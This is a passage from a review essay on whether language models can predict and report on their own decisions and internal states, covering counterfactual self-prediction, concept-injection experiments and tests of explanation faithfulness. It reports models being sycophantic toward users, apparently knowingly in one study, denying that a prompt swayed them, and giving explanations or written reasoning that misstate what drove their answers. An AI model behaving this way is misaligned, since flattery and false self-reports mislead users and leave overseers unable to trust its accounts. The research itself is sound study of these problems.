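A gap of 1.34 multiplies or divides the odds by about 4, and a gap of 5.46 by about 235. If Qwen were evenly split on a redacted case, the first gap would move its probability of "yes" to 79% or 21%, and the second to 99.6% or 0.4%. Both models would have come closer to their redacted answers if they had ignored the question about themselves and decided the case they were shown.

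The last row is the most surprising. The user asked the model to rewrite the case without race and gender, and the researchers supplied a correct rewrite as the model's reply. The user then told the model to imagine it had never seen the original and to answer the redacted text alone. The model had the exact direct question in its context, but its answers were still much further from those it gave when shown only the redacted case than they were with no instruction.

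### Less bias and worse forecasts

The gap doesn't measure discrimination, so Christian and Mazor used a regression to test whether race and gender help predict a model's answers once its answer to the redacted case is known. With no instruction, race and gender did help predict the answers of both models. The two measures can move in opposite directions, as in this invented example, where the log-odds for the redacted case are 0.

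| | Answer for a man | Answer for a woman | Difference between them | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | −1 | +1 | 2 | 1 |
| With an instruction | +5 | +5 | 0 | 5 |

The instruction removed the discrimination but made the forecast five times worse. When the redacted text was in the conversation, race and gender also no longer had a significant effect on either model's answers, but the gaps were 3.81 and 7.25. The three simpler instructions only partly reduced group biases. Both models still favoured Black people under all three, and Qwen's preference for women became slightly stronger when it was told to ignore gender or to say what it would have decided without knowing the person's gender.

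Some corrections also overshot. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured male applicants by 0.67 with no instruction, but favoured female applicants by 1.95 when asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's gender. Telling Qwen not to discriminate in the same scenario moved it from favouring female applicants by 0.22 to favouring male applicants by 1.19.

A model that can't ignore a detail could still correct for its effect, but only if it can roughly estimate the direction and size of its bias. *Strangers to Themselves* tested this ability on the older scenarios. When models were given only a description, their forecasts of how their decisions would vary had a correlation of −0.11 with the actual variation. After they read the exact questions, the correlation was 0.26, again no better than when they were asked about AI agents in general, even though models differ especially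 widely in these decisions.

### How much is a general shift?

A large gap might come from a general tendency to say "yes" rather than a failure to work out each decision. Qwen did have this tendency. With no instruction, its answers to the full cases were already more positive than its answers to the redacted ones (t = 3.82 over the 65 scenarios), and the tendency was much stronger when it had to say what it would have decided without the extra information (t = 8.21).

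These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap the tilt explains. With 65 scenarios, a t of 8.21 means the average shift is about as large as the shifts' standard deviation. If the shifts follow a bell curve, subtracting the average would reduce Qwen's gap from 5.46 to about 3.7. With no instruction, the same correction reduces the gap from 1.34 to about 1.2. So the tilt may account for about a third of the larger gap, and the remainder is still about three times as large as the corrected gap with no instruction. For GPT-4.1, Christian and Mazor report a significant tilt towards "yes" only for the instruction to ignore the details and for the redacted text, not for the question that produced its largest gap.

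Greater confidence in the forecasts could also explain part of the gap. If a model's log-odds for a redacted case are 3 (95% "yes") and its forecast is 9 (99.99% "yes"), the case adds 6 to the gap even though the model forecast the right decision. GPT-4.1's average of 9.24 may include many such cases, so a count of reversed decisions would be more informative. But confidence can't be the whole explanation, because the question about not knowing raised the chance of a "yes" particularly in scenarios where the redacted case had got a "no". Greater confidence alone would have lowered the chance of a "yes" in those scenarios.

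The wording may have caused some of these reversals. "What would your decision have been if you didn't know" suggests that the decision would have been different, and the mention of race and gender suggests that someone suspects unfairness. A model might respond to those hints by changing a "no" to a "yes" without estimating what it would have decided. Adding the same sentence to cases that never mentioned race or gender would show how many reversals the wording alone causes.

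The results also come from two fairly old models. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) describes a related task, in which a model speaks as a character who can't hear or understand something the model has read. Open models used the forbidden content in most replies, even though most of these models correctly identified what the character could perceive. So a model can identify which information to leave out and still use it. Most of the six proprietary models used only what the character knew. This doesn't show that they would also correctly predict what they would answer without a piece of information, because keeping a secret is easier to check against the text than estimating a decision.

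People can, to some extent, act as if they don't know something. In *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*, Mazor, Firestone and Phillips showed 1,001 adults the solution to a game of Battleship or Hangman and asked them to play as if they hadn't seen it. The pretenders needed about as many guesses as real players, and other people couldn't tell them apart, but statistical analysis found signs of overacting. Relying on a simplified picture of one's own mind would produce that pattern, and the overshooting in the scholarship case may be a cruder example of it.

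### Would the answer change at all?

An easier question is whether a detail made any difference. *Would this change your answer?* asked this of models that had judged posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The user had added an opinion, and the model had agreed with it. Removing the opinion would change the model's answer in half the cases, and the model had to say whether it would.

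| Who answered, and about which model | "Yes" when the opinion mattered | "Yes" when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, about itself | 100% | 100% |
| The same, after training | 82% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, about Qwen3 8B | 67% | 12% |
| Qwen3.5 397B, about itself | 0% | 0% |
| The same, after training | 11% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, about Qwen3.5 397B | 32% | 3% |

Before training, the small model always said it had been swayed and the large model always said it hadn't, so each was right in half the cases and its replies contained no information about any of them. The training used other kinds of changes to prompts, so the small model's improvement is transfer from those kinds to new ones. But an outside model that read the same conversations also did far better than either model did before training.

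Zeng and colleagues found the same overconfident denial in stronger models. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 623 to a school maths problem. After the researchers inserted a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. When asked beforehand whether the edit would change their answer, both models said no. A model that reasons correctly would be right to say no, so each may have judged whether the statement was relevant instead of predicting its own mistake.

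### Asking a fresh copy

Anyone who can run a model can get its redacted answer, so Christian and Mazor gave the models a tool to get it themselves. The tool sends a prompt to a new instance of the same model, without the current conversation, and returns the reply.

| | Qwen | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Used the tool when told to ignore race and gender | 30% | 24% |
| Used it when asked what it would have decided without knowing | 8% | 35% |
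| Used it when told not to discriminate | 1% | 0% |
| Left gendered pronouns in the call ("ignore") | 78% | 33% |
| Left gendered pronouns in the call ("without knowing") | 65% | 18% |

The models hardly ever called a copy when given no instruction, so they did respond to the kind of request for which a copy is useful. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender outright in these calls, while Qwen stated the gender in 10% to 16% of them and the race in 7% to 8%. Some calls described the case but left out the question, as if the copy had access to the conversation. When the question was about not knowing the information, GPT-4.1 made a call without gendered pronouns in only about 29% of cases, and Qwen in about 3%.

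To find out what the models would do with a good call, the researchers wrote one for them. They placed a correctly redacted call in the conversation, followed by a "yes" or a "no" from the copy, and measured the model's final answer in each case. If b is the probability that the copy says "yes", the overall probability of a "yes" is

p_yes = b × p(yes | copy said yes) + (1 − b) × p(yes | copy said no)

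Suppose the copy answers "yes" 80% of the time, and the model answers "yes" 95% of the time after a "yes" and 10% after a "no". The model then answers "yes" 78% of the time overall, close to the copy's 80%. Both models mostly followed the copy's answer in this way. Their gaps were smaller than with no instruction, and race and gender no longer had a significant effect.

Part of this success is guaranteed, because the copy can't be influenced by details it never received. The experiment tests whether the model accepts the copy's decision. The result is evidence about a well-prepared system, since on their own the models seldom called the copy without passing on those details.

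### Taking the user's side

The other half of the study concerns sycophancy, which models trained in self-prediction had also failed to predict in themselves. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates over cleaning, with an account from each party. Every prompt contained both accounts in full. They varied only the order of the accounts and which one was labelled "my side" and which "their side", giving 240 prompts. The model had to answer "You" or "Them".

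The measure is how much more a model supports a party, in log-odds, when that party is the user. The average was 16.10 for Qwen, which leaned towards the user in all 60 disputes, and 9.34 for GPT-4.1, which leaned against the user in a minority of them. Instructions barely helped Qwen, whose average stayed above 11. GPT-4.1's average fell to between 2.5 and 6.6 under most instructions, but "Do not be sycophantic" lowered it to −5.94, a bias against the user.

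The models used the tool poorly here. Qwen almost never called a copy. GPT-4.1 called one in roughly 20% to 70% of cases, most often when it wasn't told to set the user's identity aside, and the calls often lacked necessary information. The researchers therefore again supplied the copy's answer, this time to a version of the prompt that labeled the parties with random letters, such as "Person D" and "Person Q".

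GPT-4.1 deferred to the copy in 79% of cases: 83% when the copy sided with the user and 76% when it didn't. Qwen's two rates were 94% and 89%. Its published overall rate, 85%, is lower than both, so it can't be right if all three rates cover the same cases. The remaining sycophancy was significant, but much smaller than with instructions alone.

Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, because they overrode an unbiased answer they could see. The results support a weaker conclusion, because GPT-4.1 also overrode the copy 17% of the time when the copy had sided with the user, which flattery can't explain. It overrode the copy only seven percentage points more often when the copy had sided against the user. The words "my side" were also still in the context when the model gave its final answer, so they could have biased that answer as they had biased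 the original ones, without the model representing this as bias.

### Running the question instead of predicting the answer

A model that calls a copy of itself obtains its redacted answer instead of predicting it. Any other model with access to the same tool could do this equally well, so good results with the tool are not evidence of self-knowledge in the sense of the earlier experiments. The model still has to recognise that its own estimate is unreliable and work out what to remove. The low rates of clean calls suggest that both were difficult for these two models.

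A single call also gives only one sample. If a copy would approve a loan in 60% of calls and refuse it in 40%, a model that reports "I would have refused" after one call is describing a single draw from that distribution. Repeated calls would show the split but take more compute.

Christian and Mazor expect calls to remain necessary as models improve, because a more capable model is also more complicated to simulate. Their argument is weakened by the fact that the model doesn't have to build a simulation from scratch. It already has the network that makes the decision, but lacks a way to run that network without the unwanted details. A future model might learn to exclude them internally, however large it is.

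Developers can also use the comparison to change the model's decision. One reply isn't enough to judge whether a model's agreement with a user is sincere, so Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, have a grader compare the reply with fresh replies to prompts that omit the user's opinion or demographic details. They then penalise sycophantic replies when choosing training examples. In three open models, this substantially reduced the effect of a user's stated opinion on the model's rating of a text, including for kinds of text left out of the training. As the answers with and without the user's information converge, there is less need to predict one from the other.

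Asking a fresh copy of the model doesn't work when the unwanted information is in the weights, because every copy has it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, told nine models to forecast events using only what was known before January 2023, although the models had probably learned the outcomes in training. They also had the models forecast later events that none could have learned about. The instruction closed 48% of the difference in accuracy between the two sets of forecasts. The later events might have been harder to forecast, but training also made a difference on the same questions from late 2024. A model whose training covered those events had an average squared error of 0.136, against 0.204 for one whose training had ended earlier, even though the second model was slightly better on events unknown to both. Models trained to reason at length showed larger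 differences than the others. Nearly 99% of their written reasoning did not mention later facts, so reading it would not have revealed that their forecasts still benefited from them.

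## Reports about internal states set by the experimenter

Christian and Mazor could check what a model said it would have decided by running the redacted case. Usually nobody knows the right answer to a question about a model's internal state, so some researchers set the state themselves. They change something inside the model, ask the same question again and see whether the reply changes. If it does, they still have to find out how the information got into the reply, because a change inside a model often changes what it writes, and then anyone who reads the text can notice it.

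### Sampling temperature

An experimenter can easily set a model's temperature, but the network has no direct access to it, because the program running the model applies it to the logits after the network has computed them. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to estimate its temperature. The model usually denied having one, and sometimes confused the term with body temperature. They then asked it to write a short sentence about elephants and to judge from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At 0.5, it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and answered "low". At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high".

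Comsa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection. By their definition, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state to the report. Here the temperature affected the wording, and the model inferred its answer from the wording. It couldn't have learned the answer in training, because the user sets the temperature for each conversation. When Gemini described how it wrote a poem, it claimed to have read the poem aloud several times. Comsa and Shanahan don't count that description as introspection, and attribute it to imitation of human writers.

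This definition deliberately does not require introspection to be direct. Some philosophers think that people learn about their own minds much as they learn about other people's, by interpreting behaviour. On that view, a model that draws conclusions from its own sentence is doing something similar to human introspection.

Song, Lederman and colleagues reply with an example in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. Suppose someone takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the reading when they wake up. The person can correctly report a fever, and the fever caused the report, but this isn't introspection. Song and colleagues therefore define introspection in AI as a process that yields information about internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with equal or less computation. They require this privileged access because self-reports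 are most useful when they reveal something an outside evaluator couldn't discover just as easily.

They repeated the temperature task with two OpenAI and two Gemini models, at 21 settings from 0 to 2. The models had to write a factual sentence, a crazy one or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). All four nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second experiment, a model that had just written a sentence judged the temperature it was written at no more accurately than other models that read the sentence.

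However, none of them beat chance, and the design made this likely. The researchers used only the lowest and highest temperatures, in equal numbers, and in two thirds of the cases the request for a factual or crazy sentence largely determined the answer. A model that bases its answer on the request scores 50% on those cases. The experiments therefore show that the request can easily make such reports inaccurate, which is a problem even on Comsa and Shanahan's definition, since it requires accuracy. They are weaker evidence that no model could have an advantage in judging its own temperature.

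A model's own probabilities might give it an advantage in judging the temperature at which its text was sampled. At a high temperature, the program more often picks tokens to which the network assigns low probability, and the model that wrote the text should be best at recognising them. Geiping's fine-tuned model could report some information of this kind, but neither temperature study used a model trained this way.

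### Decision weights learned from examples

In another design, the experimenters change a model's preferences, and nothing in the conversation reveals what they are. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the choices of 100 imaginary people, each of whom made one kind of decision. "Macbeth" always chose between condos, for example, and "Thor" between refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes, and each person had five random weights between −100 and 100. The person chose the option with the higher score:

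score = Σ_i ω_i o_i

Here o_i is the option's value on attribute i, on a common scale, and ω_i is the person's weight for that attribute. If Macbeth's weights are 80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor space, he prefers a small condo with high ceilings to a large one with low ceilings. The models were trained on 50 choices per person and were never given the weights.

The researchers then had the models make new choices and used these to estimate the weights the models had actually learned. The estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making such a choice as Macbeth and to report how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The table shows how well the reports correlated with the estimated weights.

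| Whose reports, and about which weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, about the instilled weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model trained on the choices, about the same weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on correct reports for other people | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Model trained on the choices, about weights nobody instilled | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same, after training on correct reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

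With a correlation of 0.54, the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, and with 0.74, about 55%. The best correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80. The models couldn't have used common sense to work out the instilled weights, because those were random and the original models could barely guess them. They also couldn't have inferred the weights from their own choices, because they never saw those choices while reporting.

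But a model could give these reports without examining how it decides. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training on the choices may also have made the models inclined to describe the matching weights. A model trained on 50 of Macbeth's choices may have stored the fact that Macbeth likes high ceilings, as it stores facts about other characters, and may recall it when asked. Its choices and reports would then agree because both come from the same training, even if the reports don't depend on the process that produces a choice. Singh and colleagues call Plunkett and colleagues' result the most carefully controlled positive result in the field. They add that the weights are lasting traits, so the reports reveal little about the computation behind any single decision.

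The last two rows of the table count somewhat against the stored-fact reading. Training on correct reports also improved reports about weights the models already had, such as what they thought Jean Valjean would want in a breakfast cereal. Facts about Macbeth can't explain that improvement, but ordinary ideas about people and cereal might, and the comparison included no outside model that could have relied on the same ideas. A more direct test would be to suppress a model's response to ceiling height during one decision and then ask how much ceiling height had mattered. A model that recalled a stored fact would still give its usual answer.

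### Labels computed from activations

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, asked models about a quantity that the researchers had computed from the models' own activations. One set of sentences described acts that were morally acceptable or not, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or that you hate her. The researchers recorded a model's activations h for each sentence and measured how far they pointed in a chosen direction w. They then sorted the results into two groups:

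label = 1 if w · h is high, and 0 if it is low

Ji-An and colleagues took the direction w either from a probe trained to separate acceptable acts from unacceptable ones or from a principal component, a direction along which the activations vary a lot from sentence to sentence. The model saw a list of sentences with their labels and had to predict the label of a new sentence. It did much better than chance, and the researchers concluded that models can monitor their own activations.

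However, the labels also describe the text. If w separates kind acts from cruel ones, a model can learn from the examples that kind sentences get a 1, and so can any other reader. Singh and colleagues tested this on two Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. For the principal components, they trained a simple classifier on the representations of the words before the network's layers processed them. This classifier predicted the labels about as well as the model did, and sometimes better. For the moral probe, they shuffled the labels before training the probe, which gave a direction unrelated to morality. The models' accuracy then fell almost to the level of always giving the more common label.

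The low accuracy in the second result persisted when Singh and colleagues used a Qwen model that accepts very long prompts and gave it enough examples to identify an arbitrary direction. The original prompt contained at most a few hundred examples, which is too few because activations have thousands of dimensions. Even a model that could read its activations perfectly might have been unable to work out which direction the experimenters meant.

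They raise the same objection to Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), who gave models false statements that conflicted with what they had learned in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*. For example, one prompt says that George Auriol worked in London and then asks where he worked, when the model had learned that it was Paris. The researchers used Patchscopes to measure how strongly the activations represented each city, and asked the model to predict these measurements. Gemma 3 27B chose the correct one of three groups in 48% of cases for the remembered answer and 42% for the suggested one. A classifier that saw only the names of the two answers got 55% and 48%. The names therefore contain enough information to do as well as the model did, but the comparison doesn't show that the model relied only on them, because the classifier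 had learned from 450 examples and the model had only 30.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also added a vector for the suggested answer to the activations, and the model's predictions changed as expected. Singh and colleagues reply that the predictions would change in the same way if the model derived them from the two answers without monitoring anything.

### Trying to change a score

Ji-An and colleagues also reported that models can control their activations, because a model asked for a sentence with label 1 tends to produce activations that match the label. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, object that the model can do this by writing another sentence that is kind. Even when the experimenters replace the model's reply with a fixed one, its activations may reflect the sentence it was planning to write.

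Their own experiment resembles neurofeedback, in which people watch a signal computed from their brain activity and learn to change it. They told four open models to repeat the same sentence for 50 turns and maximise a score, without explaining what it measured. The score came from a probe for sentiment, moral acceptability or truth. Higher probe readings produced higher scores in one condition and lower scores in another. In a third condition, the scores were random.

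A model that could control the reading would raise it in the first condition and lower it in the second. On the sentiment sentences, the reading at the middle layer rose in all three conditions. The researchers also asked the models to judge the sentence, for instance as positive or negative. Across the probes and these judgments, 45 of 120 comparisons between the first two conditions showed a statistically significant difference in the expected direction. All the effects were small, and 24 of the 45 involved sentiment. Some of these effects may be reactions to the scores. If the probe scores a sentence as mildly positive, the model sees high scores in the first condition and low scores in the second, and it may process a neutral sentence more positively after being praised for it.

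In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) used measures whose meaning is mostly hard to guess from the text. They found small effects in three of ten models when the sentence was fixed.

### What the outsider may know

Researchers differ in what they let the outsider use when they assess privileged access.

| Source | What the outsider may use |
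|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | the input text |
| Aoki and colleagues | the input and output texts |
| Binder and colleagues | many examples of the target's answers |
| Li | queries to the target model |
| Song and colleagues | any method that needs no more computation than the self-report |

Someone who sees only the question can't know the instilled weight that Macbeth gives ceiling height, but someone who can ask the model to choose between condos can estimate it. Plunkett and colleagues got their ground truth this way. By the resource-based definition, the model might still have an advantage. Each reported weight was an average over ten replies, while the researchers used 50 choices per person to estimate the weights. Ten choices would probably be too few to estimate five weights well.

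Singh and colleagues express their condition with mutual information, I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For a text t, activations h(t) and a label y, they require I(t; y) to be low and I(h(t); y) to be high. Taken literally, this is impossible for labels like those of Ji-An and colleagues. The model's weights are fixed, so the text determines the activations. Anyone who can run the model can therefore recover from the text any information about the label that the activations contain, which makes the two values of I equal. The condition makes sense only for an observer who can't run the model or lacks the computing resources to do so, which brings it close to the definition based on computing resources. An experimenter can avoid the problem by changing the activations while leaving the text as it is.

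### Injected concepts

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey set a model's internal states by adding vectors to its activations. He obtained the vector for a concept such as bread by recording the model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its network, added the vector on some trials, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought.

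A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and wrote coherently. It also had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, because a model that has already written an odd word could infer from its own text that something is wrong. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 first denied any injected thought, then described its mental state as its "typical amphitheaters", and only then called the phrase strange.

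With the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one, so its true rate of false alarms is probably below about 3%. The other released Claude models had no false alarms either. Opus 4 detected about as many injections as Opus 4.1, and the rest detected fewer. Some variants trained to avoid refusals often reported injections that hadn't happened. Base models did no better once Lindsey subtracted their false alarms.

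To test whether injections simply make a model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no. It didn't say yes more often. The explanation in the prompt seems to matter a lot. When he asked only whether Opus 4.1 was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept.

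Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness. The description must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state it describes, and the influence must not pass through the model's own output. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state, not merely have an impulse to say a word. He admits he didn't demonstrate this last criterion directly. He designed his question to provide indirect evidence for it, since an impulse to say "bread" doesn't by itself lead to "Yes, I notice an injected thought".

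### A word the model didn't choose

In another experiment, Lindsey asks something close to an indirect question about the model's own output. The model reads a sentence and has to say which word comes to mind. Before it can reply, Lindsey fills in a random word, such as "bread", as its answer. He then asks whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident. To answer well, the model has to compare "bread" with what it would have said. Claude models usually answer, correctly, that the word was an accident.

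Lindsey then repeated the conversation but added the vector for bread to the activations while the model read the sentence. In his example, Opus 4.1 said that it had meant to say "bread" and invented a reason why the word had come to mind, though it admitted that the reason was strange. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, Opus 4.1 called the filled-in word an accident significantly less often when the vector was injected slightly past the middle of the network.

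In control experiments, a vector for a different word didn't have the same effect, so the injection had to match the word. Adding the vector later, while the model read the question about its intention, didn't have the effect either. Lindsey also checked whether the model could still copy out the sentence, in case the injection had overwritten its perception of the text.

The visible conversation was the same with and without the injection, so a model that relied only on the text should have kept calling "bread" an accident. Lindsey concludes that the model uses its earlier activations to determine whether it was responsible for the word. He suggests that it may use its previous "intentions", meaning a stored representation of what it was about to say.

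The experiment supports the first conclusion better than the second. When a model refers back to an earlier sentence, its attention heads use the activations it computed while reading that sentence, which Lindsey had altered. If the model worked out again which word the sentence suggests, it would use a representation that now has something to do with bread, so "bread" would seem a natural answer. Answering again in this way would also explain why the vector had to match the word and why it had no such effect when added after the reply. Lindsey describes a range of possibilities between recomputing the answer from the raw text and reading a stored intention.

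One could test this by altering only the activations at the last position before the reply, where the network computes its next word, and leaving those for the sentence unchanged. If the model still accepted "bread", a stored prediction would explain this better than rereading the sentence would.

It is also unclear whether the model's new answer is a mistake. The answer is wrong about what happened, because the model didn't choose "bread". But with the vector injected, the model might have said "bread" if it had been free to answer, and then its indirect answer would match its direct one. In a related experiment, Lindsey found that models named the injected concept well above chance when asked which word they were thinking about. For Opus 4.1, that experiment worked best with injections in later layers, which didn't make the model accept the filled-in word, so the result doesn't show what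 the model would have said here.

### Misleading prompts taken for injections

A model might detect injections because it notices anything unusual, whether in its activations or in the prompt. To test this, Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection but a misleading instruction, such as "You are obsessed with X". They used open models because they couldn't alter the activations of Claude models. The table shows how often each model reported an injection when its only other option was to say that nothing had happened.

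| Model | Nothing done | Real injection | Misleading prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Gemma's first two figures show some detections and no false alarms, which looks like a weaker version of the result for Opus 4.1. But Gemma reported an injection over four times as often when only the prompt had changed as when there was a real injection. This mistake is understandable with only two options, because the prompt had pushed the model towards a topic, and "injection" described that better than "nothing" did.

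Singh and colleagues therefore also ran a version with "prompt manipulation" as a third option. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B with one wording of the question:

| What happened | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Real injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Misleading prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

When the model detected a real injection, it named the prompt as the cause almost as often as the injection. It still answered "injection" more than twice as often for real injections as for misleading prompts, so its answers contained some information. But the rates varied widely between concepts, and with another wording the model performed close to chance. The other models also did not reliably distinguish real injections from misleading prompts.

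These results may not apply to Claude. For most of the open models, the best results came from injections in very early layers, often layer 2, where the activations are still close to the input. An injection there is almost like a change to the text, so confusion between the two is less surprising. Lindsey's best layer for detection was about two thirds of the way through the network. However, Singh and colleagues also tried later layers, and they report the settings at which each model was most often right.

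Lederman and Mahowald (2026), as summarised by Singh and colleagues, instead argue that models detect that something is wrong but can't reliably tell which concept was injected, and often guess a common word such as "apple". Guessing can't explain the successes of Opus 4.1, which had to name the right one of 50 words. But detecting and naming could still be separate processes. An injected vector for bread makes a model more likely to write "bread" whether or not it detects anything. A mechanism that detects anomalies in general could therefore produce "I notice an injected thought", while the vector itself supplies the word. The reply would be correct even if nothing in the network connected the detected anomaly with bread.

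Detection rates may also be low partly because models don't report some of the injections they detect. According to Singh and colleagues, Macar and colleagues (2026) located a circuit in Gemma 3 27B that detects anomalies. By adding a single learned vector, they increased reports of injections by about 75% for new concepts, while the underlying computation stayed largely the same. This suggests that a model's training as an assistant affects how strong the internal signal has to be before the model mentions it.

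### Why privileged access is not enough

Singh and colleagues accept that Lindsey's test meets the condition of privileged access, because the text doesn't reveal whether there was an injection. But the test doesn't establish second-order computation, their other requirement for introspection in the strong sense. Since every layer of a transformer takes internal activity as its input, a computation is second-order only if it also uses a representation of the model's own processing.

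They illustrate the difference between privileged access and second-order computation with an imaginary mechanism. Suppose an injection makes the activations unusually large, and a feature that responds to large activations directly raises the probability of the sentence "My activations were altered". The report would be accurate and would depend on the internal state, and an outsider who saw only the text couldn't match it. Yet the mechanism could be as simple as the lookup for final digits in Haiku's addition circuit. It needn't represent the activations as the model's own, or the change as something done to them. A model can therefore have privileged access, which concerns what an outsider lacks, without second-order computation, which concerns how the model itself works.

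Singh and colleagues don't have a direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another. As evidence, they suggest looking for a representation of abnormal processing that responds to many kinds of abnormality and that the network also uses for other purposes, such as hedging an answer. The representation should also respond to the injection itself, not just to a side effect such as larger activations. One could test this with injections that leave the size of the activations unchanged, and with ordinary inputs that make the activations large.

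Their condition is stricter than some purposes require. A developer who wants to know whether someone has tampered with a model could use any reliable alarm, however simple its mechanism. The mechanism matters when the alarm has to work outside the test conditions, because an alarm that responds only to large activations would miss tampering that keeps activations at their normal size.

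## Explanations tested as predictions of the model's other answers

A model's explanation of why it did something is also an indirect statement about its other outputs. If a model says it refused a request because the request was dangerous, this implies that it will refuse other requests that are just as dangerous and answer similar ones that are harmless. An experimenter can send the model those requests in fresh conversations and count how often it behaves as implied. Because an explanation covers every case to which the stated reason applies, it can be tested on more outputs than a forecast such as "the second letter will be u", which concerns only one.

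*Would this change your answer?* includes such a check of an explanation by an outside investigator. Gemma 3 27B was given a program with a function called randomNum(max, min) and answered that randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 9, when it returns 2 to 11. The investigator proposed that the names "max" and "min" had caused the mistake, which implies that neutral names should prevent it. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 replies with the original names and in 1 of 30 with "a" and "b".

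An explanation can pass this kind of test and still misdescribe how the model produced its answer. Haiku's explanation that it carries the 1 predicts its correct sums, but nothing in the traced calculation corresponds to carrying.

### How much an explanation helps

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures how much better an observer can predict a model's answers after reading its explanations. A model first answers a question, such as whether a described patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the question, the answer and a related question, for instance about a patient who differs only in age. It predicts the first model's answer to the related question, once without the explanation and once with it. If A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without explanations and A₁ its accuracy with them, the normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is

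NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

The NSG is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanations deliver. It is 1 if they make every prediction correct, 0 if they don't change accuracy, and negative if they lower it. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, so the NSG is 9.55 / 27.5, or about 35%.

The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of yes-or-no questions. In six of the seven datasets, each record describes one person, and the questions cover topics such as diabetes, income or whether an employee will soon resign. The related question was about another record from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. The seventh dataset consists of dilemmas in which a car must hit one of two groups. Averaged over five predictors, the NSG was positive for every model, ranging from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B.

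Some failures don't show up in the averages. The NSG was 42.8% on the diabetes questions but 6.0% on the car dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car drive on into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it follows a principle of not taking active measures. But it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and the women. Roughly 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

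The size of the gain also depends on the predictor. Qwen3 32B improved from 65.0% to 76.9% (an NSG of 34%) and Gemini 3 Flash from 79.4% to 84.2% (an NSG of 23%). Without explanations, all the predictors expected too many changes. For example, gpt-oss-20b predicted a different answer in 35.4% of the cases where the answer had stayed the same, and explanations reduced this to 18.2%. An explanation could therefore raise the score just by convincing the predictor that a small difference between two patients rarely matters. A predictor that always guesses "same answer" would be a useful comparison.

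A predictor may also solve the task itself and ignore the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had language models of up to 15 billion parameters predict the labels that small classifiers assign to texts. On several datasets, the predictors were right over 70% of the time without seeing explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour. Explanations generally added little. The NSG subtracts A₀, the accuracy without explanations, but a low NSG can still mean either that the explanation contained nothing useful or that the predictor didn't use it.

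### Explanations written by other models

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, regardless of which model wrote it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the NSG for the three strongest models of each family.

| Family | Own explanations | Other models' explanations | Difference in points |
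|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
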